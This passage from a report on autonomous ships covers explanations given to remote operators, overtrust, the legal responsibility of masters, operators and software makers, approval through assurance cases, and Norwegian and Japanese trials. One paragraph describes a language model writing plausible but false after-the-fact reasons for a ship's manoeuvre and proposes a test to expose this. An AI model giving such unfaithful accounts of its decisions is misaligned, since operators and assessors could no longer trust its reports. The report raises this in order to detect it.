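Hitoshi Yoshioka and Hirotada Hashimoto developed the Osaka system, and Hashimoto hopes that its explanations will earn the trust of maritime workers. There is little evidence yet on whether such explanations do so. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares estimate in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) that about one-fiftieth of the literature on automation transparency remains when a search is limited to autonomous ships. Ranjan and colleagues found notably little validation of how explanations affect trust in autonomous vessels, and turned to research on cars instead.

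The review covered 25 studies published between 2015 and January 2023. In most of them, participants experienced automated driving with and without explanations and then filled in questionnaires. Fourteen studies used driving simulators and eight used videos. The median sample was 40 people, and the largest was 2,586.

| Outcome | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|
| Trust and preference | Generally positive, but not always statistically significant |
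| Understanding | Statistically significant in all cases |
| Anxiety | Lower in most cases, but not always significantly |

A non-significant result from such a small study doesn't rule out a useful effect. If researchers split 40 people into two equal groups, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. None of these outcomes measures whether people made better decisions, which is the bigger problem for operations centres. Twelve of the studies also involved fully autonomous cars, whose occupants are passengers, whereas a remote operator is there to intervene.

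The best evidence for giving operators explanations comes from a 2024 review by van de Merwe and colleagues, which Ranjan and colleagues summarise. The review covered several safety-critical fields and found that making an automated system's inner workings observable improved people's situational awareness and performance without adding to their mental workload, though this doesn't guarantee that a particular display will help.

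Explanations can also mislead. *IMMENS*, by Barnhoorn, Rakhorst-Oudendijk and colleagues, describes a prototype for Dutch naval ships that highlights links between goals, tasks, constraints and resources. When a user points to a medical evacuation, the display highlights the helicopter, its position on the map and the goal of keeping personnel safe. Naval experts and human-factors researchers evaluated the prototype in a scenario with a frigate escorting another ship, and the links helped users understand the proposed plans. But the display doesn't show how the linked items are related, and the designers warn that a user could mistake a constraint that limits a goal for one that is essential to it.

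Overtrust, meaning more trust than a system deserves, is harder to spot because it can look like success. In the invented example below, software proposes 100 manoeuvres, of which 95 are right and 5 are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts right proposals | 90% | 99% |
| Operator rejects wrong proposals | 60% | 20% |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 88.5 | 95 |
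| Wrong manoeuvres accepted | 2 | 4 |

The operator trusts the software more and makes more correct decisions overall, but accepts twice as many wrong manoeuvres. A trial that includes only good advice, like the survey of Antwerp students and professionals, can't detect this increase in accepted mistakes. A better trial would give explanations to some operators but not others, include wrong proposals, and count how often each group steps in. If each operator judged one wrong proposal, the trial would need about 80 operators per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of wrong proposals rejected from 80% to 60%. It would need fewer operators if each judged several wrong proposals, but they may become suspicious after the first.

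### A message 12 minutes before the closest point

The crossing encounter shows what an operator could use. Both ships travel at 12 knots and will collide 20 minutes after the encounter begins. With 12 minutes left, the other ship is 3.4 nautical miles away, still 45° off the starboard bow. Porathe (2019) quotes a guideline from a Nautical Institute book, to aim for a closest distance of 2 miles in open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters. If these are restricted waters, the 30° turn that would have given 1.46 miles at the start is no longer enough, because it now gives only 0.88. The software therefore plans a 40° turn, and the operator might receive this message:

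> Turning to starboard in 60 seconds, from 000° to 040°.
>
> Reason: ship crossing from starboard, 3.4 miles, bearing steady at 045°. Collision in 12 minutes if neither ship acts. Own ship gives way under rule 15.
>
> Expected result: pass astern at 1.1 miles.
>
> Doubt: faint radar contact 1.5 miles away, close to the new course. Not visible on camera. Check before the turn.
>
> Alternative: slow to 6 knots and pass astern at just under 1 mile.

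She can read this in less than half a minute and compare the bearing and distance with her own radar picture. The doubt tells her where to look for the one thing that might justify stepping in. If she finds a small boat there, she can slow the ship instead of turning towards it. If she needs more time, she can delay the turn by about 40 seconds. After that, a 40° turn no longer gives a distance of 1 mile. These figures assume that course and speed change instantly, so a real system should calculate them from the ship's measured handling.

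A more fluent message could be useless:

> The navigation system is monitoring another vessel. After analysing all available sensor data, it has selected the best COLREG-compliant manoeuvre with 97% confidence.

The operator can't tell which vessel the message refers to, which way the ship will turn, or when. The 97% could be the probability that the vessel exists, that the manoeuvre follows the rules, or that it will prevent a collision. The wording would be the same if the software were about to turn to port across the other ship's bow. She has to either accept the plan without checking it or work out the whole encounter herself before the ship turns.

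Even the useful message helps only if it gives the values the software used in its decision. If a separate language model writes the reason afterwards, it may produce a plausible one that had nothing to do with the decision. An assessor can test for this by rerunning the simulated encounter without the crossing ship. If the autonomous ship still turns and the message still cites a vessel crossing from starboard, the explanation is false.

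## Who is responsible for a delegated task

An operator who reads a clear message and lets the ship turn has taken part in the decision, but someone else may have to answer for it. People use "responsible" in at least four senses. It can describe the person or software that performs a task, or the person who supervises it. It can also describe whoever is accountable for the task within the company, and so has to explain a bad result and accept discipline. In the fourth sense, it describes whoever is legally liable, which can mean paying compensation or facing punishment.

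The table applies these senses to collision avoidance on an ordinary ship and on the invented coastal ship in open water.

| Sense | Ordinary ship | Coastal ship with nobody on board |
|---|---|---|
| Performs the task | Officer of the watch | Navigation system |
| Supervises it | Master | Remote operator |
| Is accountable in the company | Master | Master, ashore |
| Is liable to outsiders | Usually the owner | Usually the owner, possibly also the centre's operator or the software maker |

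Giving the task to software changes who performs it and, on this ship, who supervises it. The master is still accountable, and software can't be, because nobody can discipline it, fine it or collect money from it. The Code's definition of an agent uses "responsible" only for performing or supervising a task.

### One master at a time

Under paragraph 14.2.1 of the Code, the master is responsible for safe operation at all times, whatever the mode. Several masters may take turns on one voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. That master should be human and have the means to intervene (paragraph 8.7.3).

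When command passes to or within an operations centre, or between centres, the new master should have enough time and information to establish situational awareness, and should be fully familiar with the ship and the centre before assuming responsibility. This takes longer than transferring the controls, which can pass between stations in a second. If the controls move at 02:00 and the new master accepts command at 02:12, the old master is responsible for 12 minutes for a ship he can no longer steer. The company can avoid this by briefing the new master first and then transferring command and controls together.

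The master may work ashore only if there are no "crew or persons on board". IMO probably had working crews in mind, but the wording also covers a pilot, a technician who boards to repair a radar, and survivors the ship has picked up. Read literally, it would require the master of an unmanned ship that rescued fishermen to be on board at once, even if he were 100 miles away. Under Chapter 21, there should be arrangements for rescued people to talk to the operations centre, which suggests that the master would stay ashore. A flag state should settle these cases when it approves the ship.

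### What the 2025 proposal changed

Most of these rules are older than the adopted text. In March 2025, Germany circulated a draft rewrite of the chapter on people, *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), with the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the shipmasters' federation IFSMA, the transport workers' federation ITF and the Nautical Institute, a professional body. The draft narrowed the chapter to manning and training because other chapters now covered the design of displays and controls.

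| Issue | Draft proposal, March 2025 | Adopted Code, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Master's responsibility | At all times, in every mode | The same |
| Several masters on one voyage | Allowed, if the flag state approves the manning | Allowed, without that condition |
| Taking command remotely | Time to become familiar with the ship and the centre | Also time to establish situational awareness |
| Names of those on duty | A crew list that includes remote operators | Records showing that the company meets its manning documents |
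| Remote work as sea service | Remove the provision, because existing rules cover it | The flag state may accept it when certificates are renewed |

The sponsors also shortened the main rule, which had given the master "ultimate responsibility and authority" over operational decisions. They kept the responsibility but removed the authority, citing clarity. In the adopted Code, the master's overriding authority appears in chapter 11, as one of several matters that a company should consider in its safety procedures. This is weak support for the master's authority, because a master who is responsible for everything needs to be able to tell the company that the ship will wait for better weather.

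Another deleted sentence would have given the crew on board authority over remote operators on safety matters. The sponsors preferred the phrase "clear lines of authority and responsibility", which remained in the text. They also proposed that remote operators should not confirm the safety of tasks that the flag state wants done on board, such as a rescue from an enclosed space. Under the slightly stricter wording of the adopted Code, operators should not be assigned such tasks at all.

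Germany and the other sponsors left open whether one master may be responsible for several ships. An IMO working group had supported the idea in principle but wanted a detailed discussion of the conditions first. That discussion had not taken place, and the sponsors suggested postponing it to the experience-building phase. The adopted Code provides for centres that operate several ships, but accordingly has no rule on masters responsible for more than one.

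Bua (2023), in *Utviklingen innen autonome og ubemannede skip og rollen til kontrollrommet*, a presentation for the Norwegian Maritime Authority, asked how many ships a single control-room team could handle. Current trials do not show how many ships one master could handle. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes one person ashore who oversaw three Norwegian vessels in early 2026, but each vessel still had its own bridge team.

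The omission matters in an emergency. If a master commands two ships and one catches fire, he should hand over command of the other. He remains responsible for both until the new master has had time to learn the situation of the ship he is taking over. A centre that lets one master command two ships should therefore keep a second master briefed on every ship.

### Two companies and a software maker

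The shipping company's duties come from the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which contains the SOLAS rules on how companies manage safety. Paragraph 5.7 of the MASS Code extends those duties to the operations centre. If a separate firm runs the centre under its own safety management system, as paragraph 11.3 allows, it needs a document of compliance for itself and a management certificate for each centre.

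The centre's system supplements the ship's and doesn't replace it. The centre's certificate for each ship should state how the two systems relate, and the arrangement should maintain the level of safety the shipping company has established. The shipping company therefore has to make sure that the people in the centre can operate its ship safely, even if it employs none of them.

Problems are likely when one company makes a decision and another bears the consequences. Suppose a remote-operations firm serves three shipping companies and a storm leaves it with too few operators. Its duty manager decides which ship gets help first, but each client is responsible for its own ship. The contracts should settle how many ships a master may command, who can order a ship to stop, who installs updates and who keeps the logs. They should also protect the master's authority from both the shipowner and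 the remote-operations firm. If the firm employs the master, its manager could pressure him even when the shipowner does not.

Software makers have much lighter duties. Under paragraph 10.5, they should support their accountability mechanisms with oversight, impact assessment, audit and due diligence. A maker could do this by recording who approved each version, keeping the test results and appointing someone to investigate faults.

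None of this makes the maker pay for a collision. The Code provides certificates for ships and operations centres but not for makers, so a flag state that loses confidence in a maker has no certificate to withdraw. It can refuse to approve ships that use the maker's software, but that mainly hurts the ships' owners. The shipping company should therefore put the substance of paragraph 10.5 into the purchase contract, including access to the logs and a duty to report defects found on other ships.

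### The treaties underneath

The Code is voluntary and must conform to the law of the sea. Three treaties limit its provisions on the master and crew, and all three date from when ships carried both.

Article 94 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires every flag state to ensure that each of its ships is in the charge of a qualified master and officers, with a crew suited to the ship in number and qualifications. The article does not explicitly require the master to be on board, so a government can argue that a qualified master ashore is enough. It would be much harder to argue that a ship needs no master, which is probably the strongest legal reason why the Code requires a human one. Article 98 also requires flag states to make masters help people in distress, a duty that depends on a person who can receive the call and decide what to do.

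Criminal jurisdiction is less clear. After a collision on the high seas, article 97 allows only the flag state, or the state of which the accused is a national, to prosecute the master or anyone else in the ship's service. Its drafters were thinking of people at sea. If a Filipino master commands a Norwegian ship from a centre in Portugal, Portugal may want to investigate conduct on its own soil. Lawyers could dispute whether article 97 prevents Portugal from prosecuting.

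Under COLREG rule 2, nothing in the rules excuses a vessel, its owner, its master or its crew from the consequences of neglecting the rules or the precautions that good seamanship requires. The list does not mention remote operators or software makers. Rule 2 also allows a ship to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. Following the formulas from the chapter on testing is therefore not a complete defence for anyone.

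Rule 5 requires a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means. An operator who watches live camera pictures and hears sound from the ship's microphones can reasonably claim to keep one. It is more doubtful whether software alone can. The rule doesn't explicitly require a human, which helps the maker argue that software is enough. But "sight and hearing" are human senses, and the purpose of the lookout is a full appraisal of the situation, which a detector that only draws boxes around ships doesn't provide.

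The STCW convention applies to seafarers serving on board. Its watchkeeping rules require the officer in charge to be physically present on the bridge or in "a directly associated location", such as the chartroom. This is why paragraph 14.1.3 of the Code lets a flag state treat an operations centre as directly associated with the bridge. Other governments could reject that comparison, since a chartroom is a few steps from the bridge windows and an operations centre may be in another country. They would have a stronger legal case than the flag state, because a voluntary code cannot amend a treaty.

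### Who pays after a collision

Civil liability for collisions mostly depends on fault. Under the Brussels collision convention of 1910, which many maritime countries follow, the owner of a ship at fault has to pay for the damage. When both ships are at fault, their owners share the cost in proportion to the blame. If a court puts 80% of the blame on one ship, its owner pays 80% of the other ship's loss. If nobody was at fault, each owner bears their own loss.

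Victims can be worse off when software replaces an officer. An officer who misjudges a crossing has probably been negligent, and the owner pays for the mistake. If software misjudges the same crossing, the victim may have to show that a person was careless in designing, testing, installing or supervising it. A careful maker and a careful owner could both escape liability, even though an officer would have been negligent for the same manoeuvre. A court could avoid this result by judging the ship's behaviour as if a person had been steering, but owners and victims cannot yet rely on that.

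Pollution law is stricter, because the conventions on oil pollution from tankers and from ships' fuel generally make the owner liable without proof of fault. They also require the owner to carry insurance for ships above a certain size. The owner's liability for a fuel spill would be much the same whether an officer or a computer had run the ship aground.

Owners can usually limit what they pay. Under the 1996 protocol to the convention on limitation of liability, the cap depends on the ship's tonnage. For property claims it is 1.51 million special drawing rights, a unit based on several currencies, for ships up to 2,000 gross tonnage, and 604 more for each additional ton up to 30,000. For the coastal ship, at 3,000 gross tonnage, this gives:

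1,510,000 + 1,000 × 604 = 2,114,000

That is roughly US$3 million, which would cover only a small part of the loss if the coastal ship sank a large container ship. The cap protects owners, charterers, managers and operators, and people whose acts they are responsible for. A remote-operations company might qualify as a manager or operator, but an independent software maker probably would not. A victim with a large loss therefore has a good reason to sue the maker if the evidence points to a defect.

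### Four countries

In practice, national law decides most of these questions, and it varies between countries. In the United Kingdom, the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 defines a master as anyone other than a pilot who has "command or charge of a ship", which can include someone ashore. But the Act defines a seaman as someone employed or engaged on board, which excludes remote operators. Offences that apply to masters and seamen may therefore cover the person in command ashore but not a remote operator who gave the wrong order.

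Japan's Mariners Act has traditionally assumed that the master is physically present. For example, it has required him to command the ship from the deck when it enters or leaves port. A master in an operations centre can't comply with such a rule, so a ship with nobody on board needs an exemption or a change in the law.

South Korea has passed a separate law, the Act on the Development and Commercialisation of Autonomous Ships, which took effect in January 2025. Before that, liability for accidents and the roles of remote operators were unclear, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commercialization of Autonomous Navigation Technology in Shipbuilding Industry Approaching*. The legal directory Chambers lists "liability systems" among the subjects of the Act but reports a lack of specialised insurance for cyberattacks, system malfunctions and failures of remote control. A rule on who pays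 is of limited use to a victim if the liable company can't buy insurance. The OECD's *Annex A. Recent measures for the shipbuilding sector* classes the Act as industrial policy, which fits its main purpose of letting companies develop and test these ships.

Norway is revising its general maritime laws. *Norway to update maritime regulations* (Lokmat Times) reports that when the government ordered a review in 2024, the responsible minister gave autonomous systems as one of the reasons. *Shipping 2026* (Lindhartsen, Relling and Kilde, 2026) says a separate amendment to the Ship Safety and Security Act will allow fines for shipping managers and masters who fail to comply with safety and security measures. It makes sense to include managers for autonomous ships, because a manager's decision about staffing may matter more than anything the master does during an incident. The Norwegian Maritime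 Authority also lists a study on jurisdiction over operations centres, which is the problem of the Filipino master in Portugal.

Neighbouring countries can agree to reduce the differences between their rules. Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have agreed to standardise their requirements for autonomous vessels (Courthouse News, *With new agreement, North Sea countries aim to set common autonomous shipping standards*). Common technical requirements would help a ship cross the North Sea, but would not determine whom a court in Rotterdam should hold liable.

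### Ninety seconds before impact

Suppose the coastal ship is heading north at 12 knots, and another ship is crossing from starboard at the same speed. The navigation system underestimates the other ship's speed and predicts that it will pass astern. The system detects the error 90 seconds before the ships would collide and alerts the master, who is alone on watch in the centre and busy supervising a third ship as it enters port.

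The two ships are now 0.42 nautical miles apart. If the master needs 20 seconds to respond, a 30° turn to starboard leaves about 160 metres between the ships' centres, assuming his ship turns instantly. If he needs a minute because he first has to make the other ship safe, the distance is about 70 metres. His own ship is 90 metres long and would turn more slowly than assumed, so the two would probably collide in both cases.

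Under paragraph 14.2.1, the master was responsible throughout. But paragraph 8.7.4 says he should have had ample time and sufficient information, and he had neither. The Code doesn't say whether his responsibility is reduced when others fail to give him these. Investigators would learn very little by examining only the master's actions, so they should ask what each party could have done earlier.

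The person monitoring the coastal ship had a chance to notice the danger if his screen showed the other vessel on a steady bearing for ten minutes, but the chance was poor if he was also bringing in another ship. If the screen showed the same wrong speed that had misled the software, he had almost no chance, and the maker has more to explain. The company must explain why one person was watching two ships during an arrival. If its watchkeeping plan allowed this, the flag state that approved the plan must explain that too. The other vessel's officer also bears some blame, because rule 17 required him to act once the coastal ship alone could no longer prevent the collision.

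A civil court would probably start with the coastal ship's owner, whose ship had to give way and didn't. The staffing makes fault fairly easy to prove. Fault would be harder to prove if a rested master had been watching only that ship and the software had passed every reasonable test.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations like this one. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human may likewise absorb the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, which protects those who built the system or chose to use it. The master in the example could easily be blamed in this way, because his name is on the watch list, he was responsible under the Code, and he did not press the button in time.

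The objection has merit because the rule can also make ships less safe. If a company can blame a collision on the master, it has less reason to investigate why the software was wrong or why he was in charge of two ships. It may replace him and leave the next master with the same problems.

Defenders of the rule can reply that sharing responsibility is worse. When five organisations share a task, each can plausibly say that another was in charge, and a problem may get no attention. With a single master, other ships, the coastguard and the crew of a pilot boat can deal with one person who can decide immediately. The rule also gives a master a strong reason to refuse a second ship, because he knows he will answer for both.

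That reply is convincing only if he can refuse without losing his job. Having one person in command prevents confusion during the voyage, but that doesn't mean the same person should carry most of the blame afterwards. In the UK armed forces, duty holders may accept only risks that match their seniority, which shows that accountability can go up the chain of command.

One way to separate command from blame is to make owners liable without proof of fault, as pollution law already does. Victims would no longer have to identify who was careless or understand the software. Owners choose the system and the staffing, already carry liability insurance, and can recover money from the maker by contract. But a small owner may have little bargaining power over a large maker, whose standard terms may exclude most claims.

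Holding the maker liable would put pressure on the party that can correct the software for every ship at once. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does something similar for cars. The person in the driving seat has immunity from many driving offences while an authorised system is driving, and an authorised company answers for how the vehicle drives. Liability is harder to assign on ships, because several makers may supply the radar, the detector and the navigation system, and each can blame the others. An injured fisherman could claim against a maker under the European Union's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, but a shipping company could not use it to recover the cost of a damaged ship.

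Making an owner or maker pay still doesn't protect the master's licence or keep him out of court. The guaranteed response time from the discussion of takeovers is more useful for that. If the centre has promised to answer within five minutes, and the ship must alert it at least five minutes ahead, an alert that comes only 90 seconds ahead is a failure of the ship and its software, unless the other vessel turned without warning. If the alert comes six minutes ahead and nobody answers in that time, the centre has failed, and investigators can ask whether the master or his roster was the cause. A flag state could also use the limit as a fair rule for discipline, so that it would not punish a master for missing a deadline that no one could have met.

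Somebody still has to check that such promises are realistic. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, published by the engineers' institute IMarEST in October 2026, the institute's Liam Talbot argues that people should be able to trace each requirement of the Code to the evidence behind it and to whoever provides and accepts that evidence. For the collision above, this would mean naming who is responsible for the five-minute promise, for the tests of the ship's early warning, and for the decision to let one master watch two ships.

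## How ships have been approved so far

Before a ship can operate, the flag state has to decide whether to approve it, based on the ConOps, the hazard analysis, the test reports and the results of takeover drills. Each covers only part of the question, so an assurance case connects them. For example, ten thousand simulated encounters may show that the software gives way correctly to vessels it has detected, but not that it detects them.

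It begins with a claim about what should be true of a particular ship in particular conditions. The argument explains why the claim follows from smaller claims that someone can check. Evidence supports each smaller claim, and the submitter states any assumptions. If an assumption later proves false, the flag state can see which part of the argument depended on it.

### A short case for the coastal ship

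The main claim for the invented coastal ship might be that in coastal transit, within its operational envelope, it avoids collisions at least as well as a comparable crewed ship. The argument is that the ship has to detect and avoid other vessels and, when it can't cope, get help or reach a fallback state in time.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The ship detects other vessels early enough to avoid them (weakest step) | 300 approaches by small boats without a miss | Boats on the route resemble those in the tests |
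| It gives way correctly to the vessels it detects | Simulated encounters, with sea trials to check the simulator | Other crews behave roughly as in the simulator |
| It alerts the operator in time, and she responds within five minutes | Simulated alerts, and 300 unannounced drills without a late response | She supervises no more ships than during the drills |
| If nobody responds, it reaches a fallback state safely | Tests of each fallback response | Enough equipment still works to carry it out |

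Detection is the weakest step because the other claims also fail if the software misses a boat. An undetected boat doesn't make the software give way, call the operator or enter a fallback state. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because three hundred approaches without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 1%. A 1% miss rate would mean a collision about every ten years if the ship passes 500 small boats a year and would hit one in 50 of them without turning. If the testers used fibreglass motorboats and the local fishermen use low wooden ones, the tests don't establish even that 1% limit for the boats the ship will meet.

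The comparison with a crewed ship also requires an estimate of how often officers miss such boats. Accident records can't provide this estimate because most missed boats pass unharmed.

An assessor can accept part of a case. IMO allows a flag state to impose operating conditions, so the state could require the ship to keep away from fishing grounds at night and approve its other operations. This narrows the claim to one that the evidence supports better.

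Doubts about individual claims also add up. If the assessor is 95% confident in each of the four supporting claims, and the doubts are independent, she should be only 81% confident that all four are true. Four strong reports may therefore still make a fairly weak case. Since the submitter writes the case and wants approval, the flag state should ask someone else to look for ways each claim could be false, and record the answers.

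### The Code's five steps

Annex 1 of the Code doesn't list an assurance case among the documents for approval. The closest document is a summary, due only at final approval, in which the submitter explains why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one and declares that it has demonstrated compliance. Submitters who write the argument that late will tend to fit it to whatever evidence already exists. They would do better to draft it at the start and use it to choose the tests.

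| Step | What the submitter provides | What the flag state does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | ConOps, outline design, high-level risk assessment, first approval basis, list of actions | Reviews the approval basis for approval |
| 2. Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, more detailed design documents, task allocation summary, analysis of gaps in the rules, test plan | Approves the preliminary design and the test plan |
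| 3. Testing | Procedures before the tests and reports after them | Follows the tests, and may issue provisional certificates |
| 4. Final approval | Final design documents, updated risk assessment and task allocation summary, equivalence summary, proposed survey requirements | Decides whether the ship meets the approval basis |
| 5. Operation | Updated documents if the concept or its assumptions change | Decides how much to reassess |

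The approval basis lists the requirements that tests must show the ship meets. Under the Code, it is expected to change significantly during the process and can be updated in light of test results. This is sensible when a test reveals an unforeseen hazard, but it also lets the parties relax a requirement that the ship has just failed. A log of every change, with the reason and the name of the official who agreed to it, would make it easier to distinguish these cases.

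The design documents in step 2 include statements of the submitter's approach to safety, maintenance and emergencies, and a matrix of systems and equipment. By the end of the step, the documents should rest on the same assumptions as the risk assessment, particularly about safeguards. For example, if the risk assessment counts a thermal camera as a safeguard but the equipment matrix doesn't list one, the assessor should notice the mismatch during this step, before anyone tests the ship.

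The gap analysis lists the ship's deviations from other rules. IMO doesn't expect it to cover every relevant rule at the end of step 2, but the table of documents in annex 1 doesn't list it again after that. The MASS Record has to include the finished list of authorised deviations, so the flag state should set its own deadline for finishing the analysis.

The steps may overlap, and the amount of detail should depend on how complex, novel and risky the ship is. An autonomous lookout on a crewed bulk carrier therefore needs much less documentation than an uncrewed container ship.

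### Carrying cargo during the tests

A provisional certificate lets a ship start work once its individual systems have passed their tests, with extra safeguards such as a temporary crew. The flag state must also have accepted any simulation results and approved the updated design documents. It sets the certificate's period and area based on the submitter's proposal in the test plan. The operations centre gets its own provisional certificate. The usual surveys apply in addition to those in the test plan.

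A temporary crew makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose the coastal ship completes 200 provisional voyages without an accident, but its crew take over 12 times. Some of those takeovers may have been unnecessary, and others may have prevented a collision. The company should record each takeover, replay it in the simulator without the crew's intervention, and count it as a failure unless the replay shows that the ship would have stayed safe.

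The Code sets no time limit on provisional certificates, so a ship could in principle keep its temporary crew for years while it waits for final approval.

### How a second ship reopens the assessment

Changes other than software updates can also reopen the assessment. The submitter should re-evaluate the ConOps after changes to hardware, operations or management, and the ship needs an additional survey after any change to its list of operations centres. If the ship moves to another flag, its certificate lapses, and the new flag state must be fully satisfied before issuing a new one.

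The assurance case shows why adding a second ship to an operations centre, the example IMO gives in the Code, can reopen the first ship's approval. The assumption in the third row of the table is no longer true, even though the first ship itself has not changed.

In the head-on meeting described earlier, the software had to call the operator at 4.4 nautical miles. If the second ship can occupy her for another four minutes, the software has to call her at 6 miles. The case then fails if the software can't assess the situation reliably beyond 5 miles, even though the same software passed the tests.

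The Code says only that it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions. Adding a second ship doesn't change the first ship's list of centres, so it doesn't trigger an additional survey of the first ship on that ground. The second ship might also fly another flag. Each flag state involved has to approve the centre's master plan for watchkeeping, which gives the first ship's flag state an opportunity to ask how the second ship affects the five minutes.

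A similar gap appears if a centre loses its certificate for one ship. The flag state that issued the certificate should review the other certificates it has issued for the centre, but this provision doesn't cover certificates from other flag states. Those states may not learn of the problem unless the centre or the first flag state tells them.

### The operations centre as a source of assurance

The arrangement in the third row of the table relies on an operator to answer the ship's call. The operator may also have to notice that the ship is doing something dangerous when it hasn't called. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* describes a project on the role of operations centres. The project studied how operators ashore can detect and diagnose hazardous deviations in time to act, and whether a monitoring centre could help assure that autonomous ships are as safe as crewed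 ones.

BOAUT starts from the fact that designers intend autonomous ships to deviate from their planned missions when the ships detect hazards. If the coastal ship leaves its planned route, the operator may therefore be unable to tell from the chart whether it is avoiding a kayak or following a false satellite position.

She also has little time to tell them apart. At 12 knots, a 30° turn takes the ship away from its route at a tenth of a nautical mile a minute. If there is shallow water half a mile to that side, she has five minutes to notice the turn, find out why the ship made it and bring the ship back. If she takes a minute to notice the turn and three to find the reason, she has only one minute left to bring the ship back. An alarm that sounds whenever the ship leaves its route would help her notice the turn sooner, but it would also sound every time the ship correctly gave way.

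A reason attached to each manoeuvre would not be enough for operators at the centre to tell a justified deviation from a hazardous one, because a false position may produce a logical reason for a wrong turn. A radar picture of the coast could reveal the false position. To show that operators can tell the two apart, the submitter should run drills that mix both kinds of deviation and measure how often operators recognise each in time. If the drills included only hazardous deviations, an operator who overrode everything would score well.

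### Norway's cargo ships give up their crews one job at a time

The best-known ships with autonomous functions were in service before the Code took effect in July 2026. Their approvals are precedents for the Code's process but do not show how well that process works.

*Yara Birkeland* is an electric container ship that carries fertiliser along the Norwegian coast from Herøya to Brevik. Its owner, Yara, reported in 2024 that it had made 175 voyages of about an hour each since the spring of 2022. The ship's first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, took place in March 2023. Three people remained on board to supervise and monitor the ship. Kongsberg, whose technology the ship uses, says the ship originally had a crew of five and expected that to fall to two once the technician moved ashore. An operations centre in Horten monitors the ship and can take control of it.

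The voyage count is weak evidence for the software. It includes the voyages before March 2023, and a crew was present on all of them. Even if all 175 had been fully autonomous and free of accidents, the accident rate could still be as high as 1.7% per voyage, based on the calculation used earlier for accident-free years.

In 2024, Kongsberg Maritime announced that DNV had given approval in principle for a chief engineer ashore to serve *Yara Birkeland* and two electric barges, *Marit* and *Therese*, owned by the grocery group ASKO. An approval in principle is an early judgment that a concept can meet the rules, before the final design and tests have confirmed it. From a desk in Horten, the engineer would monitor and control each vessel's power management, ballast water and deck machinery. The display shows all three vessels together, and the system has a "high attention mode" for a vessel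 that needs help.

DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority were to oversee the tests. The master and navigator stayed on board, in contact with the engineer by radio and camera. These were sensible precautions, but someone on board could still hear a failing pump and call the engineer, so the tests don't establish that one engineer can look after three ships with no one on board.

Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that three ships were sailing without a chief engineer on board by July 2026. ASKO intends to run one ship, *Marit*, across the Oslofjord without a crew. While it waited for final approval, *Marit* still had two people on board who could take control. The plan is to move the navigator ashore next and the captain last. This order would fit the Code, which allows the master to work ashore only when nobody is on board.

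Yara and Kongsberg both say the rules are why there is still a crew on board. Håvard Nordahl of the research institute SINTEF told Krogness in an interview that both the technology and the regulations are immature. His explanation is more convincing, because a regulator who still lacks evidence that a ship is safe without a crew has good reason to require one, which looks to the owner like a regulatory delay.

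In late May 2026, the SEAMLESS project demonstrated in the Oslofjord that one crew ashore could manage several vessels. If more than one ship has a problem at the same time, another remote crew takes responsibility for the additional ship. A single demonstration can show that this arrangement is possible, but not whether there would be enough staff to take over on a foggy night, when the second crew's own ships also need help.

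SINTEF learned what approval requires through interviews and meetings with the regulator, DNV, the technology maker and the ship operators, and it has contributed research to the new regulations. A small group of organisations has therefore built the ships, assessed them and helped to shape the rules. This is hard to avoid when few others have expertise in a new technology, but it is a reason for a second flag state to examine the evidence itself before copying a Norwegian approval.

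### Japan certifies ships in commercial service

Japan has added autonomous navigation to ships in commercial service on longer routes. The Nippon Foundation, a charity, launched the MEGURI2040 project in 2020 with the goal of having half of Japan's domestic vessels operate unmanned by 2040. *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, a 173-metre ship that carries trucks loaded with milk and other farm products, may now navigate autonomously on commercial voyages. ClassNK certified the ship on 27 January 2026, and it passed the transport ministry's inspection on 9 February, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026).

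The ship dates from 2016, and its owner, the shipping company "K" Line, had it fitted with sensors that supply data to the navigation system. The route between Kushiro and Hitachi has many fishing vessels, rough weather and fog, so it is a much harder test than an hour's sailing in a Norwegian fjord. In the first trials, which began in October 2023, the system's operational rate averaged 96%. The partners then kept improving the system, including automatic speed control, and ran further trials.

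The 96% probably measures how much of the time the system was in use, not how safely it navigated. On a 20-hour passage, the other 4% would be 48 minutes. If people took over then because of fog and fishing boats, the system was not in use in the conditions that matter most. An assessor would need to know what happened during that time and how often the crew corrected the system while it was running.

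The Maritime Executive doesn't report who supervises the system or how many crew remain, so we can't conclude that the certificate allows the ship to sail without people. *Hokuren Maru No. 2* was the third MEGURI2040 ship to receive this certification. The first, certified in December 2025, was a ferry for passengers and vehicles. The Code excludes passenger ships, so an approval like the ferry's has to rest on national rules.

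### An empty ship with a full control room

Reach Subsea, a Norwegian offshore company, has gone furthest in removing the crew. Fenstad (2026) reports in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* that the company's first two uncrewed vessels were sailing in the North Sea and in Australian waters by May 2026. *Reach Remote 1* is 24 metres long and maps and inspects the seabed. People ashore operate it, with a full overview of the vessel on their screens.

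Bjørg Mathisen Døving, a vice-president at Reach Remote, told Fenstad that the company had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on crewed vessels. This test resembles the Code's benchmark but is narrower, because good control from ashore isn't enough to put out a fire or rescue a fisherman. However, a small survey vessel carries less fuel and does less damage in a collision than a cargo ship, so the authorities could reasonably accept weaker protection against some emergencies.

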